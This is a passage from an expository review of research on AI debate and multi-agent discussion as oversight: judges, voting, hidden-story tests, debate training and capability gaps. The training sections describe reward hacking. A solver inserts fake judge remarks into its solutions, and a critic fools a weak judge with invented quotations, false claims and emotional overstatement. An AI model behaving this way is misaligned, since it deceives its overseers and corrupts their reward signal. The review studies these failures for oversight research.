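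If Δ changes linearly with the probability of conflict, an experiment using all four levels would need about as many problems as one using two. About 325 problems at each level, or 1,300 in total, would be enough to detect a 10-point difference between low and high. The middle levels would also show whether the change is linear. BoardgameQA has 1,000 test problems at each level, which is enough for this experiment, although the judge would have to be weak enough to leave room for improvement. Detecting a 5-point difference would require generating new problems or running several debates per problem to reduce the noise.

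Even when both conditions offer two options, Δ can grow just because the baseline falls. The experimenter should therefore also report the shares of answers that debate changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong at each level of conflict.

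## Other tests with conflicting evidence or disagreeing models

Fiddien varied how often rules contradict each other. Larger studies have looked at conflict between the statements in a puzzle, between documents, and between the answers models give before seeing one another's. Most of these studies use multi-agent debate, in which the participating models, called agents, debate without a separate judge.

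### Knights, knaves and spies

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) tested groups of agents on Knight-Knave-Spy puzzles, in which the solver has to work out every player's role. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either.

The sample puzzle has three players and a hint, guaranteed to be true, that exactly one of them is a spy. Violet says the number of spies is odd. Uma says Violet is lying. Xavier says exactly one of Violet and himself is a knave.

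One is an odd number, so Violet is telling the truth and can't be a knave. Uma is therefore lying and can't be a knight. If Xavier's statement were true, he would have to be the knave, since Violet isn't, but knaves never tell the truth. His statement is therefore false, so he isn't the knave either, and he must be the spy because knights never lie. That leaves Uma as the knave and Violet as the knight.

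In Wu and colleagues' puzzle, Uma's contradiction of Violet is a useful clue because it shows that one of them is lying. In BoardgameQA, two rules can contradict each other without either being false. Wu and colleagues also varied the number of players, not the number of contradictory statements, and recorded how much the agents' first answers disagreed.

Three agents each proposed a full solution, then discussed the players one at a time. After each discussion, every agent could revise its solution. A majority vote on each player decided the final answer, and a stronger model such as GPT-5 chose when there was no majority. Other runs each made one change: adding a fourth agent, using a different mix of models, showing the agents one another's confidence, letting them choose the order of the players, or going through the players twice.

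The first three columns below come from Wu and colleagues, who counted a puzzle as solved only if every role was right. The last column is the gain divided by the share of puzzles that the first vote got wrong.

| Players | Vote before discussion | Vote after discussion | Gain | Gain as a share of initial errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% | +52.0 points | 63% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% | +40.7 points | 43% |
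| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% | +32.7 points | 34% |

The gain from discussion shrank as puzzles got larger, even though larger puzzles left more errors to correct. Discussion therefore corrected a smaller share of the errors on larger puzzles.

The gains are large partly because the first vote did poorly. On four-player puzzles, the average agent solved 35 percent alone, twice as many as the group solved by that vote. This can happen when two weak agents outvote a strong one. After the discussion, the average agent solved 77 percent. Much of this improvement could come from weak agents adopting the strong agent's answers, which would help the group without producing any correct answers the strong agent didn't already have.

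Model strength mattered most. Three copies of GPT-5-nano beat three copies of GPT-4.1-mini at every size, and a mixture of strong models did best. For a team of weak agents, changing the order, the number of passes or the visibility of confidence made almost no difference. Adding a fourth agent helped, but it was the strongest one, so the gain may also come from model strength.

Some initial disagreement also helped. In a regression on 745 games that controlled for initial accuracy, groups that began without a clear majority finished with about 8.5 percentage points more of the roles right, possibly because they had no wrong majority to defer to. They also agreed less during the discussion, so GPT-5 may have settled more of their answers.

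Wu and colleagues measured how often an agent that began a round in a wrong majority ended it with the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 34.4 percent of the time, GPT-5-mini 30.0 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one team, only 3.6 percent. These are the closest figures to how often a correct minority persuaded a wrong majority, which the study did not count directly. Some of these agents may have found the mistake on their own, and the dissenting agent may also have been wrong.

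In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of the same model discuss questions with known answers. When the copies began split two to one and ended unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer in 73 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the model. In the other 17 to 27 percent, they settled on the dissenter's answer or a new one.

Weak agents seem to have trouble recognising a good argument. Wu and colleagues had DeepSeek R1 rate the agents' reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. When GPT-5-mini gave highly rated reasons on eight-player puzzles, its teammates reached the right answer 80 percent of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini, which had stronger teammates, the figure was 93 percent. The ratings are rough evidence, since DeepSeek R1 had the correct solution in its prompt and may have rated arguments as sound because their conclusions were right.

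### One agent per document

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) studies conflict between documents that a model retrieves to answer a question. Two documents may disagree because the question is ambiguous. For example, one gives the birth year of Michael Jordan the basketball player (1963) and another gives that of Michael Jordan the professor (1956). A third document may give a false year, 1998. A good answer includes the first two years and leaves out the false one. There is no stated preference for one document over another.

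In their method, each agent gets one document and answers from that document alone. An aggregator model reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation. The agents read the aggregator's response and defend or revise their own answers, and the aggregator then writes a new combined answer. The process ends after three rounds, or earlier if no agent changes its answer.

The table compares this with putting all the documents into a single prompt. FaithEval contains misleading documents, and AmbigDocs contains ambiguous questions. RAMDocs, which Wang and colleagues built, combines both and adds irrelevant documents. A response counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no wrong ones.

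| Model | FaithEval, single prompt / multi-agent | AmbigDocs, single prompt / multi-agent | RAMDocs, single prompt / multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% / 43.1% | 54.2% / 58.2% | 32.6% / 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% / 57.7% | 41.2% / 52.7% | 20.6% / 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% / 38.5% | 51.5% / 63.0% | 25.0% / 28.0% |

Much of the benefit comes before the agents exchange anything. On FaithEval, Llama scored 37.8 percent after one round, in which each agent answered from its own document and the aggregator combined the answers. Reading the documents separately therefore accounts for 10.5 of the 15.8 points gained over the single prompt, and further rounds added the other 5.3.

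Wang and colleagues took 200 questions that each had two right answers, with one document supporting each answer, and varied the amount of misinformation by adding one, two or three documents that supported a false alternative. Scores fell by 46 percent for both the single prompt and Astute RAG, a method that groups documents by whether they agree and trusts the most reliable group. The multi-agent method also got worse but scored highest at every level. This doesn't show that it became more useful as conflict increased, because it could have stayed ahead while its lead shrank.

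### Why exchange alone may not beat a vote

Early studies of multi-agent debate, such as Du et al. (2023), reported that debate beat a majority vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found the opposite when they compared the two using five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1 percent alone, 73.8 percent with the best form of debate, and 76.9 percent with a vote among the five first answers. The corresponding averages for Llama 3.1 8B were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4 percent.

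Part of discussion's earlier advantage over voting has been traced to programs that failed to find the answer in a model's text. On school mathematics problems, discussion led voting 75 to 67 percent with an older method of extracting answers. When the agents had to state their answers in a fixed format, voting led 94 to 89 percent.

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which agents only count answers. Picture an agent's belief as an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball, and in each round it adds a ball for every answer it hears, including its own. Suppose five agents each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, which is a belief of 60 percent. On average, three of the five first answers will be right, so the expected belief after one round is

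(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 60%

If all five answers happen to be right, the belief rises to 80 percent, and if only one is right, it falls to 40 percent. The average over all the possibilities stays at 60 percent. Mathematicians call a process a martingale when its expected next value always equals its current one, as with a gambler's money in a fair game.

A vote does better than this because independent errors partly cancel out. If five independent agents are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 68 percent of the time. If the agents in the urn example exchange answers once and vote again, the majority is right about 67 percent of the time, because they have all heard the same lucky or unlucky set of answers and their errors are no longer independent. Batra and colleagues measured this loss of independence on questions where the agents initially disagreed. After twelve rounds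 of discussion, three agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each reconsidered the question alone.

The martingale result requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it hears. This holds if identical agents all hear one another, but it can fail if they hear only some of the others or start with different beliefs. A more doubtful assumption is that agents only count answers, so a valid proof has the same effect in the model as a bad guess with the same answer.

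Real agents respond to more than counts. Batra and colleagues found that showing Qwen3.5-9B another agent's reasoning without its final answer shifted the model's preference about twice as much as showing the final answer alone. But persuasive reasoning can be wrong. The average accuracy of Choi and colleagues' Qwen agents fell from 49 to 40 percent over five rounds on formal logic, the closest of the seven benchmarks to rule puzzles, although that benchmark has only 126 questions.

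Choi and colleagues also tested a version in which each agent kept a right answer once it had given one. This raised accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50.0 to 68.3 percent. A real system can't do this because it would have to know which answers are right. Two practical versions, which steer agents towards the majority's answer, did better than ordinary discussion but on average slightly worse than a simple vote.

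### When a minority has the right answer

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, give the best reply to the martingale argument. A vote discards every right answer that only a minority gives, so discussion can beat it if agents can check one another's answers. They divide the questions into three groups according to the agents' first answers. The vote is right on a share V. On a share H, at least one agent is right but the vote is wrong. On the remaining share N, no agent is right. The gain from discussion is then

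H × R + N × I − V × L

where R is the share of H that discussion recovers, I the share of N on which it finds the right answer anyway, and L the share of V that it spoils. Suppose that out of 100 questions V is 70, H is 20 and N is 10 (invented figures). If discussion recovers 40 percent of H, finds the right answer on 10 percent of N and spoils 5 percent of V, the gain is 8 + 1 − 3.5, or 5.5 questions.

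In urn terms, checking adds extra balls for the answers that seem to hold up. Belief in the right answer rises if that answer gets a larger share of the extra balls than it already has of the urn. A right answer with 20 percent of the balls therefore needs more than 20 percent of the extra ones for belief in it to rise, and many more to overtake a wrong majority. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) similarly shows that belief drifts towards the right answer if each agent's private criticism of what it hears favours the truth.

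The evidence for this reply is encouraging but modest. Zhao and colleagues found no gain over voting with Qwen2.5-3B but a persistent gain with the newer Qwen3-4B, and gains were larger where H was larger. Across eight test sets, discussion among four Qwen3-4B agents averaged 74.8 percent, compared with 71.6 percent for a vote among 20 answers. Most of that lead comes from 60 questions on morality, where accuracy rose from 30 to 50 percent. Without them, the average lead is 0.8 points. Batra and colleagues found that discussion beat a vote by 0.5 to 1.2 points, though the smallest lead was not statistically significant. Discussion also produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more often than private reconsideration did.

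H is a better guide to what discussion can add than disagreement alone, because a split vote doesn't help if every answer is wrong. *L-MAD* (2026) covers legal questions, where an exception can override a general provision much as a preferred rule overrides another in BoardgameQA. For mid-tier models, unanimous votes were right about 70 percent of the time and split votes 48 percent. Disagreement therefore marks questions with a low baseline and more room for improvement. In some cases, one agent noticed an exception that the others had missed.

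Even so, agents may not change their answers often. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), they kept their original choice in 92.2 to 96.6 percent of cases. When the experimenters told one agent to oppose whatever it heard, the others expressed disagreement in 76.0 percent of their replies, up from 25.7 percent, but still rarely changed their positions.

### From a group to a judge

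In a debate before a judge, each answer has one advocate, however many rules support it. In the urn model, this adds one ball of each colour, which moves the judge's belief towards 50 percent but never changes which answer it favours. Δ would therefore be zero for a judge that only counted. Any effect of debate must come from the content of the arguments, which the martingale result leaves out. *TRACE* (2026) also notes that the theoretical guarantees for debate before a judge do not cover ordinary discussion among models.

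Zhao and colleagues' formula carries over if the judge's direct answer replaces the vote. When an experimenter assigns the right answer to one debater, somebody always argues for it, so N is zero and H is the judge's error rate, 1 − B. This gives the earlier formula for Δ, where R is the share of wrong answers that debate corrects and L is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If the debaters choose their own answers, both may be wrong, and debate can correct fewer of the judge's errors.

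The document experiments are less relevant to rule puzzles because the aggregator reads the agents' answers rather than the documents, whereas a judge can read every rule. The aggregator also has to decide which sources to trust, and three documents that repeat the same error can look like confirmation. In a rule puzzle, counting the rules on each side doesn't help, because one applicable rule with priority can defeat several others.

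The Knight-Knave-Spy puzzles are a closer test, since every agent sees the whole problem and the answer depends only on logic. A judge who hears one debater on each side faces no majority pressure, but a weak judge could still fail to recognise a sound argument. If debate also corrects a smaller share of a judge's errors on longer puzzles, comparing short low-conflict problems with long high-conflict ones would make debate look less useful at high conflict, even if the contradictions themselves did no harm.

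## Debaters who know more than the judge, and debaters trained to persuade

In the Knight-Knave-Spy experiments, every agent could read the whole puzzle. In most early research on debate before a judge, the debaters had read a story that the judge had not. Debate's clearest gains come from these tests, partly because a judge who hasn't read the story is close to guessing and has many wrong answers to correct.

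### Reading tests with a hidden story

These experiments take their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate such questions before human judges, with one turn per debater in one study and two in another. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, also used people in every role, but most of their 19 participants had competitive debating experience. The researchers picked questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every reader with unlimited time got right. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. The stories averaged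 27,700 characters, so each round revealed at most 1.8 percent of a story.

The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. At the end the judge gave a probability for each answer and received a score of

log₂ p − 0.05 t

where p is the probability given to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who already gives the right answer 80 percent has to reach about 83 percent for another round to pay off.

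Judges were right after 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, and the debates were 68 percent as long. Before reading any arguments, judges gave both answers a probability between 45 and 55 percent in 91 percent of debates, so without the arguments they would have been right about half the time. A single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, therefore raised accuracy by roughly 24 percentage points, and adding an opponent raised it by another 10.

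When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have been good enough at arguing or deceiving, or that their prompts did not bring out those abilities. Even with human debaters, 46 percent of the judges' mistakes came after the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story the judge could not read, and checked the debaters' quotations against the text. Debate produced a large gain, even though they paired each right answer with the most tempting wrong one.

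| Judge | Direct answer, no story | Consultancy | Debate | Direct answer with the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | not tested |

For the model judges, debate closed a little over 60 percent of the gap between answering without the story and answering with it. They were still about 17 points behind a judge that read the story.

### What the quotations supplied

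To find out where the gain came from, Khan and colleagues had debaters use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. Model judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it gave the debater with the wrong answer more ways to persuade.

Without checked quotations, the debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right, and a judge who had never seen the text could not tell. When human judges went wrong after a debate, it was usually because the honest debater made a weak case, often by choosing poor quotations. The debaters therefore helped most by finding the right passage.

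Even with the quotation check, model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite an instruction not to trust them. The same may have happened with Fiddien's judges on the liger problem.

In a rule puzzle, quotations alone would add no evidence, though they could draw attention to a rule the judge had overlooked.

### The same method with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested both situations in 2024, using 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Three of the datasets came with an article that only the debaters could read. The judge and debaters saw the same text in five others, which covered college-level knowledge, common misconceptions, graduate-level science, school mathematics, and logic. The ninth had questions with images, which everyone could see.

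Gemini Pro 1.5, then Google's strongest model, played both debaters, and four models acted as judges. The table compares the judges' accuracy after debate with their accuracy when answering directly. In the middle column, the direct answers come from judges that had not read the article.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Same text for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | no gain | debate worse |
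| GPT-3.5 | debate better | debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | debate better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | debate better | debate worse |

Debate helped three of the four judges when an article was hidden from them, but only GPT-3.5 when nothing was hidden. The evidence for that last gain is weak, because even if debate made no difference to any of the four judges, and the tests were independent, there would be a 14 percent chance of at least one p-value this low. On the image questions, where Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only judge, debate and direct answers did not differ significantly.

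Debate did beat consultancy, the weaker baseline, on all three kinds of task.

The logic dataset, PrOntoQA, is the closest of the nine to BoardgameQA. Its problems are synthetic, everyone can read them in full, and the wrong options are altered versions of the right ones. However, PrOntoQA tests ordinary deduction, with no contradictory rules and no preferences that let one rule override another. The results in the right-hand column also pool it with the other four text datasets, so they could combine a gain on mathematics with a loss on logic, or the reverse. They are evidence about visible problems in general, but provide little evidence about logic, let alone logical conflict.

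Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no significant difference to its accuracy or lowered it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges then trust their own reasoning over the debaters' better reasoning. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

The result on rounds is discouraging for rule puzzles. In the museum puzzle, Bob uses rule 2 to answer Alice's opening case, and she answers him by appealing to the court's ban. If both write their opening cases at the same time, these arguments might not appear in the first round. A judge that gains nothing from later rounds would then miss the part of the debate that settles the conflict. Khan and colleagues found something similar with hidden stories, where GPT-3.5 became markedly less accurate after the second round and GPT-4 Turbo stayed about level.

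### What carries over to puzzles with conflicting rules

The text of a BoardgameQA puzzle contains all the facts, rules and preferences, apart from some everyday background knowledge, so the debaters have almost nothing to reveal. Khan and colleagues' 28-point gain over direct answers therefore doesn't show how much debate would help on these puzzles, at any level of conflict.

A puzzle that the judge can see stays visible as conflict increases. So if debate helps more at high conflict, it must be because the debaters direct the judge's attention well or explain correctly which rule applies.

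The hidden-story tests are more relevant to *AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* if Fiddien's judges saw only the transcripts, as the liger verdicts suggest. On the three hidden-article datasets that Kenton and colleagues used, all four judges did better reading the article than reading only a debate about it. Given those results, the losses of Sonnet and Gemini are normal and Haiku's gain is surprising.

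Debate can still help on visible problems. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*When does debate help a weak judge?*) report that debate with a critic beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics once the judge was capable enough.

### Selecting the most persuasive arguments

The models that argued in these experiments had no training in debate. The 2018 proposal was to train debaters by rewarding them for winning, which could make them more informative or merely more convincing. A low-compute way to imitate such training is to have a model write several versions of an argument and keep the most persuasive one.

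Khan and colleagues generated up to 32 versions of each argument. A second model, which had not read the story and did not know which answer was right, picked the version it predicted the judge would favour. The researchers then ran a tournament among 20 debaters of varying skill and gave them chess-style ratings based on how often the judge sided with them.

Debaters with higher ratings had a larger advantage when they defended the right answer. Judges were also more accurate when two copies of a highly rated debater argued against each other. With consultants, the judge's accuracy fell, because selection improved their arguments for wrong answers more than their arguments for right ones. This is possibly because developers had already tuned these models to argue well for the truth, which left more room to improve their arguments for wrong answers. In debates, an opponent who could quote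 the story seems to have limited that improvement.

The benefit may not extend far beyond that setting. When Kenton and colleagues kept the best of four versions, Gemini Pro 1.5 became more persuasive, but judges' accuracy did not change significantly. Their experiments used fewer versions and had the debater model choose the best one, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

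Training can lead a model to new arguments, while selection can only pick from those it would already write. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model on debates against itself, again about QuALITY stories hidden from the judge. Judges were about four percentage points more accurate when the trained model debated. Training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

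Those debaters had to defend whichever answer they were given. A model trained for real use has to choose its own answer, and the reward should train it to choose correctly. Kenton and colleagues approximated this in 2024 by sorting their debates according to the answer Gemini Pro 1.5 would have chosen itself, which was right for 84 percent of the visible text questions. When Gemini argued alone for that answer, judges tended to agree whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also slightly more of the right ones.

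That trade can be worthwhile in training even if the judge's accuracy stays the same. Suppose an opponent makes the judge reject another 5 percent of the right answers and another 26 percent of the wrong ones (invented figures). Out of 100 answers, of which 84 are right, the judge makes about four new mistakes and avoids about four it would otherwise have made. Accuracy hardly changes, but fewer of the model's wrong answers earn a reward.

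### Training on visible mathematics problems

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on problems where nothing was hidden from the judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model's verdicts serve as the reward. Its weakness is reward hacking, where the model learns to give wrong answers that the judge approves.

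A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who solved a problem from a set similar to the AIME (a competition for American high-school students), and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, cast eight independent votes on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six of the eight favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The judge never changed during training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for being right.

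In the baseline there was no Bob, and the judge read Alice's solution by itself. At their best, the three kinds of training gave these results on problems that the model had not trained on:

| Training | Alice's peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Reward for correct answers, no judge | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The two-point difference is small, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak with Bob, but without him it fell while her reward kept rising. This matters because developers who don't have the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

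They also tracked how well the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Plain accuracy would be misleading. If three quarters of the solutions are right, a judge that accepts 96 percent of both right and wrong solutions is correct 73 percent of the time but has a coefficient of 0. The coefficient fell steadily without Bob and held up for much longer with him.

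The transcripts show how the baseline failed. Alice began to insert fake remarks from the judge or Bob. About 90 percent of her solutions contained such remarks when training was 30 percent complete, and nearly all did at 60 percent. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Part of the stability under debate could come from slower training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues cut the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, to a quarter of the baseline's, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. Both changes would delay reward hacking even if Bob contributed nothing. A baseline that trained equally slowly would separate the two explanations. The researchers also acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the two-point difference by counting several attempts at the same problem as independent.

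### Critics that learn to exploit the judge

Bob learned to point out real gaps in Alice's solutions, but he did not become an honest critic. He also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, for example whether a number had to be real. One version of his prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. He often followed it early in training but rarely did later, because his reward was higher when the judge ruled against Alice.

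In early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. The main experiments limited him to between 50 and 150 words, which kept the contest balanced but may have prevented him from explaining subtle errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that, without a restriction like this, debate training will by default teach models to hack the judge.

A concurrent experiment that they discuss had that problem. It used easier mathematics questions, many of which the model could already solve, and limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments. Solutions became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to condemn correct ones in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more of them. Accuracy can therefore rise along with reward hacking. Here, the solver could still improve because a good solution remained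 its best chance of a favourable verdict.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that Bob's dishonesty is acceptable in itself because developers would keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Bob can therefore argue like a defence lawyer, making the best case available whether or not it is true. They are less comfortable with his capital letters, his claims of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws, and having to limit how much he writes.

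Their argument works for training, but it does not help someone who wants to rely on the verdict itself. A critic who talks the judge out of a correct answer lowers Δ, even if the pressure makes the solver better in the long run. The 2026 experiment also provides no direct measurement of Δ. It compares a judge that reads a solution and a criticism with one that reads only a solution, whereas Δ requires a judge that works on the problem without help. (The judge model solved 66.7 percent of the held-out problems when it worked alone, eight points below Alice's best.)

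The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then used more tricks, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem, often successfully. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge. In early trials with the normal judge, letting her reply had not helped.

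In a separate test, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting Alice or refuting her. Even with this honest incentive, he improved only slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when that was its only task. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too hard to change.

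Nobody appears to have trained debaters on puzzles with conflicting rules. The mathematics results suggest that a critic would learn whichever arguments most easily fool the judge. A program that checks quotations would expose invented rules, so the critic's best remaining trick would be to quote a real rule that has priority but does not apply, as Bob did in the museum puzzle. Alice could use her reply to point out the condition that nobody has proved, so the reply might matter more in these puzzles than it did in mathematics with the normal judge.

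## The capability gap between debaters and judge

When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened the judge in their mathematics experiments, it accepted more false claims from the critic. Weakening the judge widens the capability gap, so a wider gap was harmful in those experiments. But if there were no gap, the debaters would have little to teach the judge.

Suppose a judge in an invented example answers 60 of 100 puzzles correctly by itself. With debaters about as able as the judge, the honest one corrects 8 of the 40 wrong answers and the dishonest one talks the judge out of 6 of the 60 right ones, so debate adds two right answers (Δ = +2 points). A much stronger honest debater might correct 24 of the 40, but the same model usually plays both sides, so the dishonest debater is stronger too. Δ is then +12 points if the dishonest debater misleads the judge on 12 of the 60, but −6 if it does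 so on 30.

In the museum puzzle, a stronger Alice is more likely to notice the court's ban on the strike, while a stronger Bob is more likely to find a real rule with priority and distract the judge from the condition that fails.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers measure the gap in at least three ways. They can compare the models' scores on general benchmarks, as Fiddien did to sort her judges into tiers. They can compare Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected result. Chatbot Arena computes such ratings for language models from people's votes between two models' answers. Researchers can also test the debaters and the judge on the debate questions and compare their accuracy.

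These measures can disagree about which models are close. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, list Arena ratings of 1236 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 1271 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 1377 for a version of GPT-4o. Under the Elo formula, voters would prefer Gemini's answer to Haiku's 55 percent of the time, and GPT-4o's to Gemini's 65 percent of the time. But on Fiddien's puzzles, Gemini and GPT-4o scored about the same, at 60.8 and 60.0 percent, and Haiku scored 15 points lower. Arena ratings partly reflect how much people like an answer's style, which doesn't help a model trace which rule applies.

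Task accuracy is the most useful measure of the judge because it is also the baseline for Δ. It is a poor measure of a debater who has to defend a wrong answer, because that takes persuasiveness as well as knowledge. Carro and colleagues give this as their reason for not reporting how many of their questions the debater model could answer, so the gap in task accuracy between their debater and judge is unknown.

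### Separate ratings for judging and debating

Engels and colleagues treat a debate as a game that the judge wins by picking the right answer. One model plays both debaters, who argue for three rounds, and the debater called Alice always speaks first. If the question is about an article, the judge does not see the article. The researchers took 20 questions from each of four datasets and used 13 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o, as both debaters and judges.

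Each model gets two ratings, one as a judge and one as a debater. If the judge's rating is g and the debaters' rating is h, the judge's chance of being right is

1 / (1 + 10^((h − g)/400))

A judge with the same rating as the debaters should be right 50 percent of the time, a judge rated 100 points higher 64 percent, and one rated 400 points higher 91 percent. The researchers chose the ratings that best reproduced the results of all the pairings.

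They then compared these ratings with the models' Arena ratings. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once further ability no longer helps. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, judging ratings rose with Arena ratings, while debating ratings stayed flat. The pattern was similar on QuALITY's stories and PrOntoQA's logic problems. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, both ratings were mostly flat.

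A flat line for debaters makes sense when one model argues both sides, because a stronger model improves the case for the wrong answer as well as the right one. It also means that the result can't be predicted from the size of the gap alone. As a made-up example, suppose each extra Arena point adds half a point to a model's judging rating, and a judge is right 64 percent of the time. Replacing that judge with one 200 Arena points stronger would raise accuracy to 76 percent. Using debaters 200 points weaker would narrow the gap by the same amount but leave accuracy at 64 percent.

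Engels and colleagues also estimate what happens when trusted models supervise stronger ones in stages. A model judges debates between slightly stronger models, which then judge debates between models stronger still. With a gap of 400 Arena points between the first judge and the last debaters, the estimated chance that every stage succeeds is 51.7 percent. With two stages, each would need a success rate of about 72 percent to reach that figure. The 13 models span only 274 Arena points, so the estimate assumes that the fitted lines continue beyond the data.

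This experiment cannot show whether debate helps, because it doesn't include the judges' answers without debate for comparison. Stronger judges probably know more of the answers to begin with, so they would look like better judges of debates even if they ignored every argument.

### Resolving the disagreement before the judge decides

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* includes the judges' direct answers. It compares debate with a procedure designed for judges much weaker than the models they supervise. Two strong models, called consultants, answer difficult exam questions separately, and the experimenters keep the 620 questions on which the two disagree and one of them is right. The procedure then runs as follows:

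1. Each consultant writes an argument for its answer.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, which is the premise, inference or subquestion that the disagreement depends on.
3. Each updates its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. Each writes a new argument. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the consultants agree, or for at most five turns.
5. The judge reads the transcript and gives a final answer.

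In the debate version, both consultants have to defend their original answers for five rounds.

The two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, averaged 19.6 percent when answering directly, 49.2 percent after a debate and 62.1 percent after disagreement resolution. The debate narrowed the exam's options to two, and guessing between those would give about 50 percent, so the rise of almost 30 points from direct answers to debate is not evidence that the arguments helped.

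A judge that always trusted the better consultant in each pair would have done slightly better than 62.1 percent, since that consultant was right on about 65 percent of the questions. But resolution's advantage over debate does not depend on one consultant being better than the other. On a smaller set of questions, where each consultant was right about half the time, resolution still reached 59 percent, compared with 42 percent for debate, averaged over all the combinations of judge, consultants and dataset.

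The judge has very little to do in this procedure. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Leaving out those rare refusals, the judge's accuracy is

T + q × U

where T is the share of questions on which both consultants end up with the right answer, U is the share on which they still disagree, and q is the judge's chance of choosing correctly between two competing answers. If U is 4 percent, replacing a judge that guesses with a perfect one adds only two points. In a debate the consultants never agree, so the judge's accuracy is simply q.

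Resolution beat debate for the weakest judge but lost to it for the two stronger ones, probably because a stronger judge can add almost nothing to an agreement between the consultants. The evidence comes from three judges and one pair of consultants, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The experimenters ranked the judges separately on each dataset.

Relying on agreement is dangerous because the consultants can agree on the wrong answer. On questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did so often enough that the judges scored only about 38 percent after resolution. The procedure also depends on both models trying to find the truth. If they were not, a judge that accepts nearly every agreement would offer no protection.

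### People and models judging the same debates

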